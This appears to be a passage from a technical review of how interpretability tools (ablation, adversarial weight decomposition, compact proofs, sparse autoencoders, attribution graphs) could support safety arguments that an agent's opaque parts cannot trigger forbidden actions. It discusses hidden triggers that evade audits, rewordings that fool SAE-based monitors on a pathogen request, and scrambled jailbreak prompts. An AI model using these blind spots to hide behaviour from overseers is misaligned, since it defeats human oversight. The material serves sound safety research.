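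Their method ablates each candidate backup twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the normal model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the signal depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. They also prove that a backup can be so inactive in the normal model that its activations, gradients and individual ablation effect are identical to those of an irrelevant component. Measuring opaque components one at a time would miss such a backup, however careful the measurements.

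Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing actually switches on. They studied four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal from these core neurons on a scale λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

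E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what the component contributes when the core signal is absent, and the slope γ_r is fixed. A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, which always pushes against the core neurons. Suppose the core contributes 5 logits, and a counterweight has own_r = 0.5 and γ_r = −2. Normally the counterweight contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, for a total of 3.5. When the core signal is removed, it contributes 0.5, so the total falls by only 3 logits even though the core contributed 5.

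Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at doses between them, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Slope size also correlated with how directly the weights connected a component to the core, which suggests researchers might be able to find some likely compensators before any ablation. The tested components write words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be different among other components.

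The two accounts can be compatible. A component with own_r = 2 and γ_r = −2 contributes nothing in the normal model and 2 logits when the core signal disappears, so it looks like a dormant backup even though its slope never changes. But the response is linear only for signals between normal and fully reversed, and it levels off beyond that range. Compensation may therefore offset a smaller share of the effect of an extreme value than of an ordinary ablation.

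Ablation can understate influence even without compensation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities, neither of which bounds the other. Suppose the refund agent issues a refund when the outputs of two opaque components add up to more than 3.5. Each component outputs 4 when the customer has asked for a refund and 1 otherwise.

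- On a request, the total is 8. Setting either component to zero leaves 4, so the refund still goes through.
- Without a request, the total is 2. Setting either component to zero leaves 1, so there is still no refund.
- Without a request, patching a 4 into either component gives 5, and the agent issues a refund that nobody asked for.

Ablating one component at a time makes both look dispensable, although either can cause the action alone.

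### What a low average permits

Suppose a researcher mean-ablates the agent's entire opaque part and finds an average KL divergence of 0.01 on the next token. KL divergence is never negative, so at most 1% of the tested predictions can have a divergence of 1 or more. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any given action changes by at most about 0.07 on average. An average change in loss doesn't support either conclusion, because increases and decreases can cancel.

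Both limits apply only to these prompts and this replacement. If the prompts are a fair sample of those the agent will receive, the researcher can expect a similar average in use.

To isolate a bypass, the researcher also has to hold the legible variables at their original values during the ablation, as the controlled direct effect requires. Otherwise a perfect bottleneck could do badly on the test or, more dangerously, legible components might compensate and hide a real bypass. Gong and colleagues did something similar when they removed the three main heads and froze the backups at their normal outputs. The preference for the right name then fell sharply.

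Someone could also deploy the ablated model, with the opaque part permanently fixed at constants. The opaque part would then have no influence, and the average would estimate how much the output changes. But some of Drori's pruned models did well on the sentences used for pruning and followed the wrong pronoun rule on slightly different ones, so an ablated agent would need its own safety testing.

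## Worst-case tests by adversarial search and by proof

The worst-case influence of the opaque part is a maximum over all its permitted settings. There are usually far too many settings to try them all, but researchers can still bound the maximum from both sides. Finding one permitted setting that moves the output by some amount gives a lower bound, and proving that no permitted setting moves it by more than some amount gives an upper bound.

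Suppose the refund agent's legible part favours refusing a request by 4 logits. A search finds a setting of the opaque part that adds 2.5 logits to "issue refund", and a proof rules out anything above 9. The true maximum is between 2.5 and 9, so we don't yet know whether the opaque part can reverse the decision. A longer search could show that it can by finding a contribution of 4.1, and a tighter proof could show that it can't by ruling out anything above 3.9. Only the proof could support the bottleneck argument, because a search that finds no such contribution may have missed one.

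### Why removing everything at once isn't enough

Ablating the whole opaque part at once misses components that cancel out, but partial removal can expose them. If component A adds 3 to the logit for "issue refund" and component B subtracts 3, then scaling A by a and B by b, each between 0 and 1, gives a total contribution of 3a − 3b, which can be anything from −3 to 3.

A researcher can test every on-off combination of two components, but 100 components have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, which is too many to test. Random sampling is also likely to miss the worst case. If half of the 100 components add 3 logits, half subtract 3, and each gets a random strength between 0 and 1, the total is typically about 9 logits from zero. A million random tries would almost certainly miss anything beyond 50. The worst case is 150, when all the components of one sign are on and all the others are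 off. Finding such settings takes an adversarial search, which chooses strengths to move the total as far from zero as possible.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build such a search into the training of the explanation itself. The team, half of it at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the method in May 2026 and calls it adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It splits up the model's weights instead of its activations, in these steps:

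1. *Split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents.* A rank-one subcomponent measures the activation's strength along one direction and outputs a fixed write vector multiplied by that strength. In symbols, W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, where V_c is the read vector and U_c the write vector.
2. *Keep the remainder.* The *Delta component* is whatever the subcomponents miss, Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ, so the pieces always add up to exactly the original weights. Training pushes Delta to be small.
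3. *Estimate causal importance.* A second network looks at the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a value g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 0 means that anyone should be able to remove the subcomponent there without changing the output, and 1 means that nobody may touch it. Delta always gets 0.
4. *Choose a mask.* Each subcomponent's strength is m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the subcomponent runs at 0.6 of its normal strength. If g is 1, m is always 1.
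5. *Compare outputs.* The team runs the model with the masked weights and measures the KL divergence from its original output. Training keeps this small while marking as few subcomponents as possible as important.

The values of r are either drawn at random (*stochastic masks*) or adjusted by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible (*adversarial masks*). An earlier version of the method used only stochastic masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that an adversarial search could then make the masked model's loss worse than that of random guessing.

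Requiring every permitted mask to work also rules out cheating with a lookup table. Someone could create a separate component for each training example that reproduces the model's output on that example, and mark all the others as unimportant. This would pass a test that removes all the unimportant components together, but it fails when the test leaves some of them on, because they interfere with the output.

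A weakness of the bottleneck argument is that the network in step 3 is itself unexplained. By the dimensions the team reports, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. People can use the decomposition without understanding this network as long as the masked tests confirm its outputs, but the argument then depends entirely on those tests.

### What the decomposition keeps on average

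The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these have an average causal importance above one in a million. At a typical token position, 205 subcomponents have some importance, about 2% of those 10,000.

Besides the loss, Bushnaq and colleagues report the *pretraining compute recovered*. A figure of 10% means the masked model predicts text only as well as the original did after 10% of its training. All these tests omit Delta.

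| Masks | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as strengths | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute because a model improves very slowly late in training. The second row is encouraging because permanently deleting Delta would raise the loss by only 0.01, and nothing it contained could then affect the model. The rows below are less encouraging because the roughly 205 subcomponents marked as important at a typical position produce a recognisably similar but clearly weaker model, so the rest of the weights still matter a bit.

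The cutoff of one in a million could also miss a subcomponent that responds only to a rare trigger. If a subcomponent is essential on one token in ten million and irrelevant everywhere else, its average importance is one in ten million, so it counts as unused.

### What the search found

The adversarial test allows changes only to Delta and to the part of each subcomponent that the importance network has declared removable. If its judgements were right, no amount of searching would change the output much. The divergence instead grew with every increase in effort:

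| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.2. A model that gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability has a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8, from any other set of predictions. So after 160 steps the masked model does worse than uniform guessing, because it assigns high probability to tokens that the original model rated very unlikely.

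An evaluator who stopped the search at 20 steps would have reported a divergence of 0.83, about a fiftieth of the 40.2 found at 320 steps. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, so the maximum over these masks could be higher than 40.2. The search was also limited to one value of r for each subcomponent throughout a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens each. A search that could choose new values for every prompt would find a divergence at least as large.

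However, this is a lower bound on what masks can do, rather than on what the model can do. The model can't turn down its own weights, and many of the damaging masks may correspond to no state that any input could produce. VPD's permitted masks also leave out states that some inputs do produce, which a bottleneck argument would need to cover. For example, the component that approves refunds for account 7391 has a strength of zero on ordinary prompts, so scaling it down changes nothing. No mask would expose it unless the test text contained the account number.

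### Why the team doesn't want complete robustness

A model can store more circuits than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which causes a little interference. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1, which the model can tolerate. A search that removes every circuit with a negative contribution and keeps the rest can push the total to about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 10,000 circuits should not be called important on this input just because a perfectly chosen mask can make their noise add up. They therefore make the search share its choices across a batch. A flaw that the same choices expose on many inputs is probably a real defect in the decomposition rather than a result of tuning the mask to the noise on one input.

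As a practical test of whether a decomposition is robust enough, they also ask whether it holds up under the ablations people would actually perform. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and expect the model to behave as before on everything else. That mask would be very unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated prompt, and if it did, it would harm the model's output only on that prompt.

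This is sensible for editing a model but harder to accept in a safety argument about the unedited model, where a single bad prompt may be enough to cause the failure. Defending it there requires arguing that random interference doesn't line up by itself, which is plausible for noise but assumes that the unexplained parts are noise. The team doesn't defend the current figures as good enough. It suspects that much more robustness is achievable and describes its search method as fairly primitive.

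### Small circuits that only an adversarial test rejects

The same team used its decomposition to look for circuits behind single predictions. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The team searched twice for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, once with an adversary and once without.

| Probability of "her" | 6 subcomponents, found without an adversary | 150 subcomponents, found with one |
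|---|---|---|
| Everything else removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Everything else at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Everything else at adversarial strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

In the small circuit, four subcomponents carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and two respond to "lost" by raising the odds of a pronoun. The circuit still works when "lady" replaces "princess". It also outperforms the original model, which should raise suspicion. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents are enough to produce the word but don't suppress the other pathways, which would predict something else. The circuit looks better than the model because those pathways have been removed.

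A second example gives a reason to trust the adversarial result. On the text "< u , v >", the model predicts the closing bracket with probability 0.547. When the team removed the outputs of the second attention layer from the full model at that position, the probability fell to 0.015, so the layer matters for this prediction. In the circuit the team had found for the prediction, removing the same outputs left the probability at about 1.000 in the plain test but lowered it to 0.021 in the adversarial test. The team expects the same problem wherever researchers use masks without an adversary to pick out a small part of a network, as much of the research on circuits does. Drori's misleading circuits, which also came from pruning without an adversary, are consistent with this expectation.

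### The comparison with transcoders

A *transcoder* is a small network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from the block's input, using features that are mostly inactive. The VPD team replaced all four MLP blocks of its model with transcoders and compared the result with its own decomposition. With the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the transcoders, because they were trained to match each block's output, while VPD was trained on the model's final predictions.

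The team therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions too. Some learned from the original model's residual stream, and others from a stream that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the replacements raised the loss under each condition.

| Replacement | Tested as trained | Tested under the other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
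| Transcoders trained on a stream with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders perform best in the setting they were trained for but very badly elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the transcoders having learned to compensate for one another's mistakes as well as to imitate the MLP blocks. A feature that partly corrects an upstream error is harder to interpret because it carries information that is missing from its label and may not exist in the original model. VPD avoids this problem because its pieces are parts of the original model's weights and run in that model's architecture.

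VPD is less consistent across runs than transcoders are. When the team repeated the decomposition with different random starting points, the best-matching write vectors from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained vectors score 0.13. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81. The team is unsure how much this matters, since a network may have several equally good decompositions. It would at least be awkward if two auditors identified different legible parts in the same model.

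### Proofs that assume the worst about whatever is unexplained

No search, however long, gives an upper bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) try to prove a bound using what researchers understand about a particular model. Their theorems have the form "the model's average score over all inputs is at least b." Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and outputs b, and a mathematical argument that b can't exceed the true score, whatever the weights. Running the program on the actual model completes the proof. The less arithmetic the program needs, the more compact the proof.

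Proofs about a model's accuracy range between two useless extremes. One guarantees, without any computation, that accuracy is at least zero. The other runs the model on every input to get the exact accuracy, which would never finish for a real language model. Any proof in between needs some understanding of the model and has to account for whatever that understanding leaves out. *Pessimal ablation* does this by replacing each unexplained part with whichever of its possible values does the most damage. It is the reverse of optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage.

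Pessimal ablation covers a case that VPD's masks miss. It can take a component's most damaging value from any input, so the proof would include the component that detects account 7391 at full strength on every request. The drawback is that the proof also uses the worst value of every harmless component.

### The Max-of-4 transformer

Gross and colleagues tested this on transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP block, and its residual stream has 32 dimensions. There are 64^4 possible inputs (about 16.8 million), few enough to check every one. They trained 151 of these models, which got 99.92% of inputs right on average.

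All the models work in roughly the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the output. A direct path from the last number to the logits bypasses the head and contributes almost nothing useful.

The hardest inputs are near-ties. On the input 31, 30, 30, 30, the head puts about 53% of its attention on 31 and 47% on the three 30s. An attended number's own logit exceeds the others by about 22 on average. If that held here, 31 would lead by only about 1.5 logits. Entries in the direct path are larger than that, at about 2.5. They rarely cause mistakes, but a proof that assumes the worst about them can't certify this input.

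| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2^25 |
| Best sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 |
| The same without one refinement | 0.349 | 2^21 |
| Crude approximation of the direct path | 0.0000034 | 2^21 |

The cubic proof uses only the model's split into where the head attends, what it copies, and the direct path. For a model of this form, the researchers show that it's enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, if the model is right on inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9, it must also be right on 5, 12, 40, 9. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points.

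The sub-cubic proofs also have to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, so they use the interpretation of what the head does. They assume the worst about all numbers well below the largest, since those should receive little attention. For the direct path, they give each wrong answer the biggest boost that any last number could provide, regardless of the actual last number. The best guaranteed accuracy falls to about 0.70, although the models are just as accurate as before.

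The refinement in the fourth row deals with a common way to lose accuracy. Suppose one part of the network contributes 0 when a certain token is even and 10 when it is odd, and another part does the opposite, so the total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it treats the token as even for one part and odd for the other. Gross and colleagues move the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking any worst cases, which recovers the full 10 in this example. In the real models, this doubled the guarantee.

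The last row guarantees the right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the models get nearly all of them right.

Even the good guarantees are about averages over inputs. An accuracy of at least 0.953 allows mistakes on almost 800,000 inputs, any of which could be a rare trigger. The theorem works for any precisely defined score, so the score could count forbidden actions instead. But to rule out a trigger, the proof would have to guarantee a perfect score.

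### How small errors compound

The head's preference for larger numbers comes from the product of several weight matrices. One simple pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the product with that pattern loses very little. Multiplying the matrices takes a lot of computation, though, and a proof that used less would simplify each matrix first. When Gross and colleagues tried that, the bound on the total error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

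Suppose four matrices each have a main pattern of strength 10 and an unexplained remainder of strength at most 1. The main patterns multiply to 10,000. If the remainders lined up in the worst way, the product could reach 11^4 = 14,641, so the proof has to allow for an error of 4,641. If the product were as clean as the real one, where the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the leftover, the leftover would have a strength of only about 16. We can't use this smaller figure in the proof without showing why the remainders fail to line up, and the only way to show that may be to multiply everything out and check.

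Depth makes this much worse. If each of 50 layers could enlarge an incoming error by half, an error of 0.001 entering the first layer could, in the worst case, exceed 600,000 after the last. Errors don't usually grow like this in real networks. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this, since even networks with random weights can keep noise under control. If they are right, better interpretability won't fix the problem, because the unexplained remainder has no structure to discover.

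### Bounds from both sides on real language models

More recent work applies both kinds of bound to parts of language models that people actually use. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can diverge from the model they are supposed to describe when someone rewords the input. In one example, the strongest features on a request concern growing a pathogen. Replacing words with synonyms changes the strongest features to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

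To bound the error at one layer, researchers collect the activations that a sentence and its rewordings produce and draw a continuous region around them. An adversarial search looks for the point in the region where the replacement differs most from the original, and the largest difference it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case error. A verification program then computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible difference, which gives the upper bound. At an early layer of GPT-2, the sparse autoencoder's error typically stayed below 1 in every coordinate of the residual stream. Both bounds rose in later layers. Because the search found larger errors there, the increase isn't due only to a weak verifier.

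Training the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier in the loop cut the upper bound by about 90% and left the autoencoder with fewer active features. This is much better than one might expect given the compounding problem, but it covers one layer at a time. Of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence, there were only two or three that the verifier could guarantee would stay among the strongest under rewording. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to rewording, since changing a single word to a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

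To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every output of one block falls inside the region they verified for the next. Their regions are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6. They hope to close the gap by using more computation and retraining the model to be easier to verify. They also mention provable circuit discovery by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), but that work is on image models.

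Even then, a bottleneck argument would need one more step, because these certificates limit the size of the error term but not its effect on later layers. An error of 1 in each of 768 coordinates might leave the action unchanged, or it might be the exact pattern that activates an opaque component downstream.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

If worst-case errors compound and no short proof can prevent this, one option, suggested by Gross and colleagues, is to replace the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case. They take the idea from *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. It involves treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, then revising the estimate. Mathematicians often reason informally in this way about statements they can't yet prove.

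If we know only that each of the 10,000 small contributions is at most 0.01 logits in size, a proof has to allow for a total of 100 logits, far more than the refund agent's margin of 4. If the contributions are also independent and equally likely to push either way, the total exceeds 4 in the harmful direction only about 3 times in 100,000. But if someone then discovers that 1,000 of them all push towards a refund whenever the customer mentions a lawyer, the estimate for those customers has to rise by 10 logits, which is more than the entire margin.

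This seems like the right way to treat interference noise, and it would avoid an absurd guarantee of 0.0000034 for a model that is nearly always right. But in a hidden plan, many small parts would push in the same direction for a common reason. An estimate that starts by presuming independence will miss the plan until somebody finds that connection, and a low estimate, unlike a proof, can't show that no connection exists.

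## Learned features and the part they leave out

Presuming independence is safer when little of the model is unexplained. Researchers most often measure how much is unexplained with a sparse autoencoder, which splits each activation into a sum of features and a remainder.

### Features plus an error term

For an activation x, the autoencoder computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, keeps the largest few, and adds up those features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

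z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

x = x̂ + e

Here z is the list of strengths, TopK sets all but the k largest to zero, b is a fixed offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the two matrices to make the error term e small. The last line is always true because e is defined as the difference between x and x̂.

Suppose the refund agent's activation is (3, 1, 0.2), and the dictionary has a feature for anger along the first coordinate and one for a refund request along the second. The reconstruction is (3, 1, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 0.2). The features account for 99.6% of the activation's squared length. But if a later layer multiplies the third coordinate by 20 and adds the result to the logit for "issue refund", the error raises that logit by 4, which cancels the agent's whole margin for refusing.

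Researchers can also use an autoencoder on the residual stream to build a bottleneck deliberately, by replacing x with x̂ at every position of one layer and discarding e. The whole stream at one depth is a cut set, so everything the earlier layers computed then has to pass through the features. However, the altered model may perform worse than the original.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI measured this increase in loss for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, then replaced the stream with the autoencoder's reconstructions. On the usual scale, where 0% is the loss after setting the stream to zero and 100% is the original loss, the result was 98.2%. This loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

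The two figures are compatible because setting the residual stream to zero greatly increases a model's loss. If the original loss is 2.00 and zeroing the stream raises it to 12.00, then a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 recovers 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%. Yet a rise of 0.18 can cancel the improvement from most of a long training run. The compute figure is more useful for a bottleneck argument, though it is two years old and describes an early attempt at this scale.

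### What the error term contains

Larger dictionaries leave smaller errors, but the error may never reach zero. The OpenAI team's formula for how error falls with dictionary size fitted much better when it included a constant that does not depend on dictionary size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remaining error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They found that about half of the error vector is a linear function of the original activation, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with a linear formula explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

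The error is always *some* function of the activation, since e = x − x̂ and x̂ is computed from x, but it is surprising that such a simple function captures so much of it. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces. But the prediction uses the full activation, including whatever the features miss, so someone who sees only the features can't use it to recover that half of the error.

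The other, nonlinear part seems different in kind. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly the same size as dictionaries grew, if the number of active features was held fixed. New autoencoders trained separately on each part reconstructed the nonlinear part less well and found less interpretable features in it. Using autoencoder outputs from earlier in the network reduced the nonlinear part somewhat, but a better search for feature strengths barely helped. Both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their size.

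Engels and colleagues also found that large dictionaries mostly have large errors on the same tokens as small ones. A supervisor could use this by treating the reading as unreliable wherever the error is large, but that wouldn't catch an error like the 0.2 above, which is small and still determines the action.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one point. A transcoder, which imitates an MLP block, describes what the block computes, so researchers can follow a calculation from feature to feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

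ŷ_n = W_(1→n) z_1 + W_(2→n) z_2 + … + W_(n→n) z_n

Here z_1 holds the strengths of the features that read at layer 1, W_(1→n) determines what they add at layer n, and ŷ_n approximates the output of layer n's MLP block.

Replacing every MLP block this way gives a replacement model. The Anthropic team's largest one for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. Its next-token prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The team kept only moderately hard prompts, where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, 30 million features left an error of 21.7%.

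Errors in early layers compound because they change what later layers receive. Image models show the same pattern. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), replacing only late layers kept performance close to normal, but replacing all layers at all positions did not. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, a perfectly faithful replacement would give similar results whether or not its inputs contained earlier errors.

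To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues put the errors back. They build a *local replacement model* in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, normalisation scales and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with features, but keep the attention patterns and scales fixed at their saved values.
3. At each layer and position, add the difference between the MLP block's real output and the features' reconstruction.

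The result reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the features are right. A dictionary of random features would match just as exactly, but with larger error terms.

With attention and scaling fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the output logits and the errors. If a feature has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature, the arrow between them has a value of 1.5. An *error node* has arrows going out but none coming in, because step 3 treats the error as a fixed number. The graph therefore shows which later features an error affects, but not what caused the error.

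One prompt, written in scrambled letters, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from. They think the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training text. People trying to get round a model's safeguards often write unusual text like this, so a bottleneck argument would be weakest on their prompts.

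Other omissions don't appear as error nodes. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for being next to the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. The graph also leaves out inactive features, although switching a feature off can be the decisive step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If an opaque component suppressed a warning feature, a reader of the graph would likewise see no sign of it.

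The local model is also less reliable away from its prompt. When the team disturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over subsequent layers, especially in the size of the effects. For pairs of features, the graph's estimate of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about a mechanism, but a weak basis for a limit on what the errors could do under other conditions.

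### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features instead of errors. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes.

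Suppose a token feeds one feature, which feeds a second, which feeds the output, and at each of the three steps 20% of the input comes from an error. The completeness score is 0.80, because every node gets 80% of its input from a known source. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, because it counts only the influence on the output that traces back to the token through all three steps.

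The table compares the scores of two example graphs from Ameisen and colleagues with the approximate scores that *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports for smaller public models.

| Replacement for the MLP blocks | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcoders, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.95 | 0.8 |

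In the Anthropic team's comparisons, moving to cross-layer transcoders brought the largest gain, and adding features helped further, with diminishing returns. Public tools have also caught up, since Draye and colleagues trained the Llama transcoder in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. But the last row comes from different models and prompts, so it doesn't measure progress since 2025. These scores also can't be compared directly with the 10% figure for GPT-4, because they measure traced influence on chosen prompts, whereas that figure measures the performance of a model running without its errors.

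Part of the gain in the second row probably comes from shorter chains. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If every step kept a share equal to the completeness score, scores of 0.80 and 0.78 would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the values in the table.

Shorter chains are easier to read, but the original model may not compute things that way. In one example, ordinary transcoders showed seven steps of Copenhagen features activating one another, while the cross-layer version moved them all to layer 1. The cross-layer version also did not show a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model has this loop, the simpler graph is unfaithful to it.

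A high score doesn't limit how much the errors can affect an action. The calculation ignores the sign of each contribution and divides its size by the total, so the result is a share rather than an effect in logits. If the contributions to "issue refund" have a total size of 100 logits, an error share of 5% is 5 logits, which is more than the agent's margin of 4. The score also uses only the errors from one prompt, so it is neither an average over many prompts nor a worst case.

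### Full coverage from uninterpreted neurons

A replacement score of 1.0 is easy to get. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built graphs from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each token. The score rises as they keep more neurons and reaches 1.0 when they keep them all, because the full set of neurons is the MLP block and leaves no error. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, and a graph of all 348,160 neurons would have perfect coverage even if nobody had interpreted any of them.

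Keeping fewer neurons makes the graph easier to read. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but across their full range they responded to a more mixed set of things. The weaker activations, which are needed for complete coverage, are therefore the hardest to label.

The comparison also raises doubts about what transcoder features represent. Across 13 public transcoders, many features closely matched one neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. These features made up a small part of most dictionaries but often around half of the activity in later layers. The researchers also retrained transcoders from different random starts. In one of their two training setups, most of the features that reappeared were copies of neurons. Only about 22,000 features recurred in a dictionary of a million. The other setup produced many more recurring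 features that matched no neuron, so features that don't copy neurons aren't necessarily arbitrary.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a smaller error term doesn't guarantee a smaller effect on the model's predictions. After they trained a simple linear correction, the most active neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than transcoders did but reproduced the model's predictions better, as measured by KL divergence. Some of what transcoders capture must therefore have little effect on the predictions.

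A fairer measure of the legible part would count only features that somebody has labelled. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, did this for Gemma 2 2B on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic procedure placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say Austin", which gave a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. In a hand-labelled version, 21 features in five groups scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

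Birardi and Paulo then tested the labels by intervention. They started from prompts about cities in the other 49 states, turned down the features for the original place and turned up those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The answer changed to Austin in 40 of the 49 cases with the automatic groups, in 38 with the hand-labelled groups for Austin, and in none with random features. This is good evidence that the labels describe real causes, even though the procedure allowed several combinations and strengths for each case. The results also show that a successful intervention implies little about coverage, because the hand-labelled groups worked almost as well with a replacement score of 0.30.

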